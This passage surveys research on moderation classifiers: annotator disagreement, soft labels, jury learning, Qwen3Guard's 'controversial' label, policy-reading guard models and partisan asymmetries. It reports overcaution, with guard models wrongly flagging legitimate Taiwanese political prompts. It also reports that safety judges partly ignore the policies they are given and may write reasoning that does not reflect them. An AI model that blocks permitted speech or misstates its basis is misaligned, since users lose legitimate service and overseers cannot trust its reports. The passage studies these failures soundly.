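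*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) compares the two kinds of label on 1,482 tweets about vaccination and immigration. Five annotators judged whether each tweet was an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. In one example, the writer refuses a COVID vaccine because they want to have babies, which leaves readers to supply the false premise that the vaccine causes infertility. With either kind of label, the F1 score reached about 0.67, and more data didn't raise it.

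They then trained a model called betabin, which predicts how the five votes will probably fall. Betabin gives a leaning and a degree of confidence in it, rather than the single number a soft-label model gives, so it can distinguish a tweet that reliably splits readers from one it has little information about. It matched the F1 score of the ordinary text model and predicted the spread of votes better. Unstated premises aren't a harm category, but they pose a problem similar to the one moderators face with coded language, because readers have to supply part of the meaning in both cases.

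Soft labels fail to distinguish the slogan from the joke. Both have a soft label of 0.44, so a classifier that learns its targets perfectly will give them the same score. Gordon and colleagues object that a distribution shows how many people disagree, but not who they are or why they disagree.

### One output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept that information by training a classifier to predict each annotator's label separately. A language model turns a post into a list of 768 numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator uses the same list to predict that person's label. The loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for the annotators who rated the post, so someone who skipped it has no direct effect on that training step.

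The classifier predicts how every annotator would vote on a post, including those who never saw it. A developer can take the majority of those predicted votes or look at them individually. For the slogan, most predicted votes would be "safe" in camp A and "harmful" in camp B, while those for the joke wouldn't split by camp.

The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts for hate speech, with at least three labelling each post. A classifier trained on majority labels reached an F1 of 57.3 out of 100 at predicting the majority label. The classifier with 18 outputs reached 59.5 and took 22 minutes to train, compared with 21 for the majority-label classifier. Training 18 separate classifiers took 158 minutes and reached only 53.5, because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train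 a classifier alone.

The two main classifiers gave different labels to 1,945 posts. In 58% of these cases, the ordinary classifier had flagged an acceptable post, often one with a slur or the name of a social group. For example, it flagged "Are the democrats guilty of treason?" as hate speech, although only a quarter of the post's annotators had. The classifier with 18 outputs let that post through, but it also let through "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which every annotator had called hateful. Only 44% of the classifier's predicted votes on that second post were for "hate".

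The variance of those predicted votes can help flag classifier errors. It peaks at 0.25 when the votes split evenly, and it averaged 0.170 when the classifier got the majority label wrong and 0.049 when it got the label right. A platform could therefore send high-variance posts to human moderators. The slogan, with a variance of 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.246, would be one of the first in the queue, though the joke would be too.

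The method works less well when annotators label few posts. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, with 82 annotators, it outperformed the ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped the 29 annotators with the fewest labels, it did better on four, but most of the differences were small. The method also can't predict the answers of anyone outside the original pool. And if the developer combines the predicted answers by majority vote, 60 annotators from camp A still outvote 40 from camp B.

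A compromise uses one output per group of like-minded annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters people by how often their labels agree and trains on the clusters. This outperformed both majority vote and one model per annotator, and took fewer resources to train than one model per annotator. The clusters come from people's ratings, so the method doesn't require a survey of their politics, but the developer doesn't learn whether a cluster is a political camp or just a group of strict raters.

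### Jury learning

Jury learning makes the developer choose whose votes count. The input is a post, a dataset with individual ratings and information about the annotators, and the makeup of a jury, usually with 12 seats. The developer might reserve six seats for conservatives and six for liberals, or four for Black women.

The model predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the post, much as a film service predicts a customer's rating of a new film. It bases each prediction on the text, the individual annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to. It then draws 100 random juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. The output also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently and the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

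For a post like the slogan, the verdict depends on how the jury's seats are divided between the camps. With seven seats for camp A and five for camp B, on average 55% of the jury would rate the slogan safe and 45% harmful, so the verdict would be "safe". With five seats for A and seven for B, it would be "harmful", and with equal seats the jury would be tied.

Gordon and colleagues trained their model on toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for every annotator, was off by 0.90. A version that used annotators' groups but not their individual habits was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individual habits. The gain was largest for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

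The researchers then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for a fictional platform, and analysed 16 of those juries. The annotators behind the original dataset were 74% white. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. These juries changed an average of 13.6% of the verdicts, mostly on posts that had divided annotators more than usual. Their political makeup differed less from the dataset's. They had a smaller share of independents, but their shares of liberals and conservatives weren't significantly different.

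The 13.6% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, since there was no agreed answer to compare them with. A developer can also pick a jury to get a particular result. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend that companies publish the composition of their juries. They also warn that a platform could use its jury to avoid taking a position or accepting blame. The method requires companies to store sensitive facts about annotators, and its verdicts are only as reliable as its predictions for small groups. Unlike members of a court jury, the jurors do not deliberate, so they cannot persuade one another.

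### How well models predict disagreement

*Beyond Consensus* sorts these methods by what they predict (one consensus label, individual answers, group answers or the full spread of answers) and by how much they let annotators share information. Researchers have moved from predicting consensus to predicting individuals, then groups, and recently the full spread, though few models predict the spread. The most successful methods learn something about each annotator and fill the gaps with information from similar annotators or the whole pool. According to the survey, most fairness tests in this field show that a model predicts one group's answers less accurately than another's, but don't specify what would count as fair.

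Researchers also need a way to score a prediction such as "44% will say harmful". Cross-entropy is awkward for this because a perfect prediction scores 0 on a unanimous post but 0.69 on the slogan, so a model's average score depends heavily on how contested the test posts are. The penalty for a confident mistake is also almost unlimited.

Manhattan distance is easier to interpret. It adds up the differences between the predicted and actual share for each label. With two labels, this is |q − p| + |(1 − q) − (1 − p)|, or 2|q − p|. A prediction of 0.30 for the slogan therefore scores 0.28, and a perfect prediction always scores 0. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) also uses the soft Brier score, which squares the differences before adding them, so a few large errors count for more.

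Unlike those two measures, Wasserstein distance suits a rating scale, because it accounts for 5 being closer to 6 than to 1. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) defines it as the minimum work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. If a model puts a quarter of the votes at 5 when they belong at 6, the distance is 0.25. If it puts them at 1, the distance is 1.25.

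The main public test of these methods is the Learning with Disagreements shared task, a competition where teams train on the same data and submit predictions for unseen items. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the third edition, which 15 teams entered. Teams predicted the spread of answers in one part and each annotator's answer in the other. The organisers scored the predictions for individual annotators by error rate or, for rating scales, by the average distance from the annotator's actual rating as a share of the scale.

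The Opt-ICL team came first overall in both parts. The table compares its scores with a baseline that always gives the most common answer or distribution of answers in the training data. Lower scores are better, and scores aren't comparable across datasets.

| What annotators judged | Spread: Opt-ICL | Spread: baseline | Individuals: Opt-ICL | Individuals: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, on a scale of 1 to 6 | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
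| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 1.200 | 3.231 | 0.119 | 0.362 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.449 | 0.595 | 0.270 | 0.345 |

The irony results are the most relevant to a classifier that labels text "safe" or "harmful". Opt-ICL's Manhattan distance of 0.422 means that its prediction of the share of annotators who found an item ironic was off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Part of this error is unavoidable because irony items had only about five annotators each. If half of all readers would find a reply ironic, a model that predicted 50% would still miss the share among five random readers by 19 points on average. Predicting individual annotators' answers was harder. Opt-ICL got 29% of them wrong, and no other team did significantly better than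 the baseline's 32%.

Opt-ICL and the runner-up, DeMeVa, both gave large language models examples of how each annotator had labelled earlier items. These examples improved Opt-ICL's results a lot, while age, gender and other demographics made almost no difference. Orlikowski and colleagues also found that demographics add little once a model has someone's past ratings. The McMaster team, however, found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller model. The three best teams all predicted each annotator's answers, then combined those predictions to estimate the spread of ratings.

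The third-placed team, twinhter, beat Opt-ICL on the last two datasets, where the same four people had labelled every item and explained their answers. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) compared five ways of modelling annotators and found that the best one depended on both the metric and the dataset. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the best strategy depended on how a dataset was put together.

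None of the competition's four 2025 datasets covered harmful or political speech, although the 2023 edition had included hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. Every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data. The competition therefore shows that models can learn the rating habits of annotators in their training data, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users needs to predict the judgments of people outside that data.

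### Noise, small samples and skewed pools

Some critics say that soft labels preserve mistakes. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that not all labels are equally valid, because people always misread some items or lose concentration. In *Beyond Consensus*, annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks, which suggests how common such lapses are.

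If those were yes-or-no tasks and the inconsistency came from random slips, about 15% of answers would be slips. Slips at that rate would raise the slogan's soft label only from 44% to 46%, but they would raise the label of a post that 2% of people find harmful to about 16%. Random noise therefore mainly affects ordinary posts, by making them look contested.

Kraus and Kroll would keep disagreement only when annotators have to draw on their own beliefs, as they do when identifying sexist or political language, because that disagreement is information. If annotators are counting words, a different answer is a mistake that the developer should correct. Even for tasks that depend on beliefs, Kraus and Kroll recommend pilot studies, practice rounds and short sessions to reduce careless errors. They also warn against writing rules so rigid that annotators agree on something absurd. In one study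 of television violence, the researchers worked so hard for agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

A platform has a reason to accept some of that rigidity, because its annotators are supposed to apply its policy rather than their own beliefs. Soft labels are most useful for the disagreement that remains once the rules are clear. If the rules are vague, a soft label of 0.44 may mostly measure how many annotators misunderstood them.

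Small samples also make soft labels imprecise. With five annotators, a soft label can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If a post divides the population 44 to 56, the soft label's typical error is 22 percentage points, and about 7% of the time all five annotators will agree, making the post look uncontested. This matters less in training than in testing. If a classifier trains on hundreds of similar posts, the errors average out, because the prediction with the lowest total loss is the mean of their soft labels. But a slogan from a small movement in a language with little training data may have no similar posts to offset the error.

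More ratings don't fix a skewed pool. If 60% of the recruits belong to camp A, recruiting a thousand people will give a more precise estimate of the same 44%. The developer can correct the skew by weighting the camps, as pollsters do. With equal weights, the slogan's soft label is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%. If the weights instead match each camp's share of the country, and camp A makes up 30%, the label is 62%.

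Weighting requires a record of annotators' politics, which hardly any hate speech dataset has. The developer also has to decide which population to match, and the country's voters, the platform's users and the people the slogan is about could all rate it differently. The same choice arises for removal decisions in Chen and Lee's simulated moderator pools. Weighting also magnifies noise when a group has few annotators. If two annotators stand for a tenth of the country, their personal quirks are counted as if that whole tenth shared them.

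Some developers fill such gaps by asking a language model to answer as a member of the missing group. *Beyond Consensus* expresses doubt about this method because the results depend heavily on the prompt and the model, can repeat stereotypes, and account for little of the variation among real people.

### From a prediction to an action

A platform must eventually either leave the slogan up or act on it, so a soft prediction still needs a threshold. Suppose that removing a post does one unit of harm for each person who finds it acceptable, and leaving it up does r units for each person who finds it harmful. If q is the share who find it harmful, the average harm per person is 1 − q for removing it and r × q for leaving it up, so removal does less harm when q is above 1 / (1 + r).

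If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5, the same as a majority vote, and the slogan stays up. If leaving up a harmful post is twice as bad as removing a harmless one, the threshold is 0.33 and the slogan comes down. Using a majority vote implicitly assumes that the harms are equal. With a soft label, the company can choose r openly and change it later without retraining the classifier.

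A single threshold still treats the slogan and the joke alike. To separate them, a company needs predictions for each camp and a rule for combining those predictions. If it removes posts only when most people in both camps find them harmful, both posts stay up, and each camp can protect its own slogans. If a majority in either camp is enough, the slogan comes down and the joke stays up, but each camp can also get the other's slogans removed.

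## Classifiers with a "controversial" label or rules supplied by the user

No single threshold suits every customer of a guard model. A school may want to block a party slogan that a newspaper needs its assistant to explain. Some developers therefore leave part of the decision to the customer. The model can return a third label for disputed content or take the customer's own rules as input with each item.

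### How Qwen3Guard decides what is controversial

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels every prompt or answer "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "unsafe" content as harmful in most situations and "safe" content as harmless in most. "Controversial" content is harmful only in some contexts, or may count as harmful in one application but not another. Developers can treat controversial items as unsafe by using strict mode, or as safe by using loose mode.

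The team had few controversial examples to train on, so it used classifiers to find more. It started with 1.19 million prompts and answers. People had labelled some of them, and several Qwen models voted on the rest. The team split this data in half and trained two classifiers on the first half, using different proportions of safe and unsafe examples so that one became strict and the other loose. Both then labelled the second half. The team kept their label where they agreed and used "controversial" where they disagreed. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process, so that no classifier relabelled its own training examples. Finally, it used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to reduce labelling errors.

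An idealised example shows where two such classifiers will conflict. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples gives an item odds o of being unsafe. Doubling the unsafe examples raises the odds to 2o, and doubling the safe examples lowers them to o/2. If both classifiers flag an item when their odds exceed 1, the strict one flags it when o is above 1/2 and the loose one when o is above 2. They therefore conflict when o is between 1/2 and 2, a probability between 33% and 67%. The proportions are invented, and the technical report is inconsistent about whether extra safe examples made a classifier looser or stricter. But the result should be much the same as putting two thresholds on one classifier's score.

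The label therefore measures disagreement between models, not between people. A soft label records how many annotators chose each verdict, but nobody polled a range of people to find out which items in this dataset were controversial. If the Qwen models that voted on a political slogan and others like it all called them unsafe, both classifiers would learn to call the slogan unsafe, even if half the country found it harmless. An oddly worded question on a rare topic could become "controversial" only because the classifiers had seen too little like it.

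The third label helps the model fit test sets with different standards. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for prompt classification by the largest version, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Alibaba's Chinese political set | 88.6 | 72.3 |

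Aegis counts more borderline prompts as harmful than OpenAI's set does, so no single mode suits both. The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 across seven English prompt sets, using the better mode for each set. Strict mode throughout would average 86.2 and loose mode 86.3, while PolyGuard, a rival with only one mode, averages 87.0. Choosing the mode after seeing the results is a fair way to show that the test sets apply different standards, but a developer can't do this when users' prompts have no labels.

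The modes differ much less on answers than on prompts. The Qwen Team suspects that some datasets label a risky prompt safe because the assistant may still answer it safely, while others label the prompt itself unsafe. A request to explain why people deny a massacre is a good example, since the harm depends almost entirely on the answer.

Another version of Qwen3Guard checks an answer word by word as the assistant writes it. This lets a system stop a harmful answer early, but the classifier may have to label a quoted slogan before the assistant has explained it. The Qwen Team acknowledges that this version is less reliable on ambiguous phrases near the start of an answer.

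### Political false positives in Taiwan

Qwen3Guard defines its category "Politically Sensitive Topics" as provable falsehoods about government actions, history or public figures that someone invents or spreads on purpose and that could deceive the public or harm society. This definition is narrower than the name suggests, and under it an opinion about a president is acceptable however rude it is. But the instructions the model receives with each item list only the category names, so it must have learned what "politically sensitive" covers from its training examples.

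Alibaba's own political test doesn't establish what Qwen3Guard learned. On its Chinese prompts, other companies' guard models scored between 5.7 and 48.3, far below Qwen3Guard. But Alibaba describes the test only as related to politically sensitive topics, so its harmful items could be falsehoods or merely unwelcome opinions. Llama Guard's only political category covers false claims about elections, so its low score probably reflects differences between the two taxonomies more than differences in the models' skill.

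In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), who work for a Taiwanese telecoms company, tested several guard models on 665 Taiwanese prompts, 133 of them unsafe. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of the 532 safe prompts, and 18 of the 21 involved politics. One asked the assistant to play Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, and write a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it could mean for Taiwan. The annotators considered this legitimate civic discussion. The prompt asked for analysis and contained no false claim, though a made-up presidential statement could arguably count as false information about a public figure.

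Strict mode roughly tripled the false positive rate, so about two thirds of the 21 prompts must have been labelled "controversial" rather than "unsafe". Loose mode would let those through, along with controversial prompts about weapons or self-harm. Because Qwen3Guard also outputs a category, a developer could use loose mode for politics and strict mode for everything else. This would still treat a made-up report of a massacre and an unkind remark about a minister the same way if the model labelled both as controversial.

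The prompts came from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and from post titles on PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board. Chu and colleagues used scores from Perspective and OpenAI's moderation model to pick 2,939 items for annotation. At least two people labelled each item and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. Annotators marked a prompt unsafe only if a guard model should block it, and left merely sensitive prompts for the assistant to handle. This standard is sensible for a guard model, but prompts labelled safe can still be controversial.

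The consensus labels also don't show how often the annotators disagreed at first. The researchers dropped items that annotators marked "Not Sure" or that fell outside the criteria, which removed 420 of the 2,009 PTT posts, probably including some of the most contested speech. About 15,000 of the 16,832 safe prompts in the full dataset were never annotated. The researchers treated them as safe because their automated scores were low.

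The sample of 21 prompts is also small. If they were a random draw from all of Qwen3Guard's false positives on such material, the political share could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 95%. A bigger gap is that the study doesn't count how many of the 532 safe prompts were political. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 6% of the political prompts if there were 300 of them, but 30% if there were 60. The study's count also leaves unclear whether prompts favouring independence or those favouring unification with China were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The result is decent evidence that strict mode is too sensitive to politics for this setting, but it doesn't show by how much.

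As a remedy, Chu and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 of the Taiwanese prompts. The resulting model, TWGuard, wrongly flagged 0.2% of the safe test prompts and caught 94% of the unsafe ones, though it had an advantage because its training and test labels came from the same process. Local data also helped it catch hate that the original model missed. In one post that Llama Guard 3 let through, the writer asked how many more years it would take for gay people to die out now that they could marry. About 69% of Llama Guard 3's misses used this style of mock-innocent question, which is common on Taiwanese forums.

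The language of a prompt is not enough to determine the right labeling standard. Chu and colleagues point out that prompts about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Taiwan and Singapore, although people speak Mandarin in both. Training a separate model for each local standard is slow, which is one reason to give a model the rules as input instead.

### Classifiers that read the policy

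OpenAI explains that an ordinary classifier isn't given the written rules but infers them from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common, so changing the rules requires retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download, takes both a policy and the content to judge as input. It writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. A developer can edit the policy and immediately run the same content again.

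"Stop the boats" is a slogan that conservative politicians in Australia and Britain have used about asylum seekers who arrive by sea. Suppose a refugee charity runs a forum and writes this policy: "Flag posts that call for keeping asylum seekers out. Allow news reporting." A news site writes a different one for its comment section: "Flag insults, threats and calls for violence. Allow opinions on immigration policy."

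| Post | Charity's policy | News site's policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop the boats" | Violation | Allowed |
| "Stop the boats. Sink them with everyone on board." | Violation | Violation |
| "The prime minister repeated his pledge to stop the boats" | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the bare slogan gets different verdicts, and neither is a mistake, because the charity and the news site want different things from their forums. The charity's policy still needs interpretation. Supporters of the slogan often say that it targets people smugglers, and a reader who accepts this may not see it as a call to keep asylum seekers out. Unless the charity adds the slogan to its policy as an example, a classifier that reads the policy has to decide whether the slogan is such a call.

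A classifier that takes rules from its user has to learn how to apply rules in general. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to do this. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies, each with a conversation that follows or breaks it. Many of the rules concern business, such as "Do not give discounts", but the set also includes "Do not discuss religion" and "Avoid references to warfare". GPT-4o labelled each conversation by checking one rule at a time.

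Hoover and colleagues' largest model reached an F1 of 73.1 on 543 test conversations with new rules. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1, although it accepts custom categories. The training data made much of the difference. A smaller model scored 33.3 when trained only on ordinary safety data and 75.4 when trained on the varied policies. The researchers also removed ambiguous rules, and their annotators agreed on all 25 test conversations that were checked for agreement. The results therefore show that a model can learn to apply clear rules it has never seen, but a vague rule, such as one against "extremist propaganda", would be a much harder test.

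Such models are still far from perfect. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the model read several policies at once and had to judge each item correctly under all of them. The larger model did so for 46.3% of items and the smaller one for 43.6%. Accuracy on a single policy can be much higher than these figures. With five policies, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than one that reads the policy.

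In the Taiwanese test, gpt-oss-safeguard received the Llama Guard policy as its instructions. It wrongly flagged 7.0% of safe prompts, the highest rate of any model tested, compared with 2.6% for Llama Guard 3. The two models evidently applied much the same written policy differently.

### Whether models follow the policy they receive

A model can score well on an ordinary safety test without using the policy it is given, if that policy bans content the model would flag anyway. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models followed the policy by changing it while keeping the content the same. The models included gpt-oss-safeguard, Llama Guard 4 and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2.

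Their basic policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child abuse, and violence and hate, and it allowed neutral information about most of them. Removing the policy changed the models' average accuracy by at most about two percentage points. The researchers then wrote one variant that made all mentions of self-harm safe and all mentions of sexual content unsafe, and another that made any mention of the five subjects unsafe, even neutral information. On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the variants should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5%.

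Most models could follow unusual instructions in other settings. When a policy said only ball sports were unsafe, they applied it almost perfectly to text about sports. Llama Guard 4 and NVIDIA's guard model did much worse, probably because single-purpose training had fixed what they classify as unsafe. Some models also made many errors when the sports policy required them to label truly harmful prompts safe. The Claude models, for example, got at least 15% of these wrong.

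In another experiment, Alloula and colleagues kept the rules but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2. The models then changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the variants. This suggests that they could interpret the rules but that the word "unsafe" triggered the standard from their training. But accuracy didn't always improve. Under the first variant, the new labels raised accuracy on the multilingual prompts from 57.5% to 68.1%, averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. Under the second, when the models also saw the assistant's answer, the new labels lowered accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%.

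Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found models much more responsive to the rules they were given. They had four small models judge whether AI agents had acted safely, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Switching policies reversed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. People had labelled half the cases in the main sample differently under strict and lenient standards, compared with about 10% of the full benchmark, so the share of reversed verdicts would probably be lower on ordinary cases.

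The two results are compatible. Weng and colleagues asked the models to be more lenient in general, while Alloula and colleagues' first variant reversed particular judgments that safety training had reinforced. A political policy could require either kind of change. A news site that asks for more tolerance of harsh language will probably get it. A charity that wants to ban a mainstream slogan, or a history archive that wants to allow extremist speeches, may find that the model's training keeps it from fully following the policy. These predictions are extrapolations, since neither paper tested such policies. The 5% figure is an average, and some models were clearly more flexible. GPT-5.2 was among the most responsive and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

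Weng and colleagues also found that rewriting a policy without changing its meaning reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. Moving the exceptions to the front was the most disruptive rewrite for three of the four models. This matters for political speech because so much of it depends on exceptions for reporting, condemnation and satire. A journalist's post could be allowed or blocked depending on where the reporting exception appears in the policy. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no reversals beyond normal variation, although 31% of the reversals that did occur were on clear cases.

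Developers can train models to follow the supplied policy more closely. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee new verdicts, because models learn to link content directly to fixed labels. It proposes training on the same content under different policies and recomputing the correct label each time. "Stop the boats" would be labeled a violation under one policy and acceptable under another, so the model could get both right only by reading the rules. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a method with the same aim in *CoPE*, called Contradictory Example Training. Their 9-billion-parameter model matched or beat far larger ones across seven areas of harm.

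A developer can also explain words that the model doesn't know. Alloula and colleagues collected prompts containing slang and events from after July 2024, and added a short explanation to each. This raised the models' F1 by 0.06 on average. Explanations didn't consistently help with the multilingual prompts, probably because the models already knew most of the terms. A note in the policy could therefore help with a movement's new code word, but do less to change how a model interprets a famous slogan.

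### Who gets to define harm

With Qwen3Guard, Alibaba decides what counts as controversial, and the developer only chooses what to do about it. With TWGuard, a Taiwanese company and its annotators make that decision. Classifiers that read a supplied policy are meant to leave it to whoever writes the policy. OpenAI says the developer "always decides what policy to use", but the developer here is the organisation that runs the service, not the person whose post or question the classifier flags.

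This makes moderation far easier to customise, because a volunteer forum can write a paragraph where it once needed thousands of labelled examples. But anyone can write the rules. A nationalist forum could flag "Refugees welcome" as support for illegal immigration, just as the charity flags "Stop the boats". A government could require every assistant sold in the country to include a paragraph against insulting the head of state. It wouldn't need to recruit annotators, who might object or talk to the press, and it could change the rule overnight.

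If models don't follow the policy, much of this power stays with the companies that trained them. Alloula and colleagues conclude that developers who mean to apply their own rules may end up applying a frontier lab's rules instead. This is worse than openly adopting the lab's rules, because the developer's published policy would mislead users about what the system blocks.

A guard model that won't treat encouragement of suicide as safe, even when told to, protects people from a careless or malicious policy, and Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable models are also easier to mislead. But the same resistance could prevent a newspaper from letting its assistant discuss a massacre in detail. People who live under censorship can't rely on this resistance to protect them, since a model trained to follow any policy would presumably follow the censor's.

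Users, courts and political opponents can read a written policy if the developer publishes it, which is a clear advantage over a set of training labels. The model's explanation of a verdict is weaker evidence. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. A better check is to run the same posts with the policy, without it, and with an opposite policy. If "Stop the boats" gets the same verdict all three times, the written policy didn't determine it.

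## Measured differences in how classifiers treat political camps

A developer can test whether a written policy drives a classifier's verdicts by changing the policy and keeping the posts the same. Testing whether the classifier treats two political camps equally is harder, because the camps write different posts. A partisan asymmetry is a difference between camps in how often a classifier flags content by or about them, or in how often it does so wrongly. Most public arguments about bias rely on how often content is flagged, although people usually want to know how often it is flagged wrongly.

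### Unequal flags and unequal errors

Suppose camps A and B each publish 10,000 posts, and 2% of A's posts and 6% of B's break the platform's rules. The classifier catches 90% of each camp's violations and wrongly flags 5% of each camp's acceptable posts.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 200 | 600 |
| Violations flagged | 180 | 540 |
| Acceptable posts | 9,800 | 9,400 |
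| Acceptable posts flagged | 490 | 470 |
| All flags | 670 | 1,010 |
| Share of flags that are mistakes | 73% | 47% |

B's supporters can truthfully complain that the platform flags them 1.5 times as often as A's. A's supporters can also truthfully complain that most flags against them are mistakes, while most against B are correct. The platform could equalise the share of mistaken flags only by treating the camps differently, for example by cutting A's false positive rate to 1.6% and leaving B's at 5%.

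A biased classifier could produce the same totals. If 4% of each camp's posts broke the rules and the classifier caught 90% of them, false positive rates of 3.2% for A and 6.8% for B would again give about 670 and 1,010 flags. Nobody can tell from the number of flags alone whether B broke the rules more often or the classifier wrongly flagged B's posts at a higher rate.

Other differences between camps can also look like bias. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) describes an apparent gap in views between posts with different political stances. The odds of the gap arising by chance seemed to be below 1 in 10^140. But that calculation treated tens of thousands of hourly view counts as independent, although each depended heavily on the one before. Account size and language, not stance, explained the remaining gap.

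Equal error rates don't guarantee equal effects either. *Spiral of Silence* (2025) mathematically models a platform that removes only toxic posts, whatever their politics. In the model, the removals change which posts people see and respond to, which can leave ideological minorities worse off. The paper also warns that users may flag a post because it is unpopular with the dominant group, so a system that relies on user flags could penalise unpopular opinions. These results are theoretical, and the size of the effects on a real platform remains an open question.

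### When the reference labels are biased

The table's error rates depend on knowing which posts break the rules. Suppose instead that only 2% of each camp's posts do, but annotators who dislike B's slogans also mark 400 of B's acceptable posts as violations. A classifier trained on their labels could show 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate for both camps, and an audit using the same labels would find no bias. Under the rules as written, however, the classifier would wrongly flag 360 of those 400 posts in addition to the 470 in the table, so B's false positive rate would be 8.5%, while A's would still be 5%.

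An auditor therefore needs judges whom both camps have reason to trust. Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues made the best-known attempt to find such judges in a 2024 *Nature* paper, summarised in Mosleh (2024), *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

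The researchers then compared the news that the two groups had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because critics might suspect fact-checkers of a liberal slant, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, there were 970 of these raters. By their ratings, the typical Trump supporter in the sample had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the typical Biden supporter. Trump supporters had still shared more low-quality news when the researchers counted only Republicans' ratings.

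A rule against misinformation would therefore have led to more suspensions in the Trump group even if Twitter had applied it evenly. This doesn't show that Twitter did so, and the researchers accept that their analysis can't rule out bias. As Reason points out, nobody outside the company knows for certain why it suspended these users. David Broniatowski, quoted in *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), says Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to QAnon after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The study period includes those removals, so some of the suspended Trump supporters may have lost their accounts because of links to QAnon, regardless of the news they shared.

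In The New American's *Study*, a conservative critic attacked the choice of fact-checkers and the ratings of particular sites. The lay ratings largely resolve that objection, and the Republican-only ratings resolve it more fully. The timing is a more serious problem. Reason finds it unsurprising that Trump's supporters shared more claims about a stolen election in 2020, and suggests that Democrats probably shared more dubious explanations for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016. Mosleh and his co-authors also say that the pattern could change over time, and that politically active Twitter users don't represent all liberals and conservatives. But they found similar associations in seven other datasets covering 2016 to 2023.

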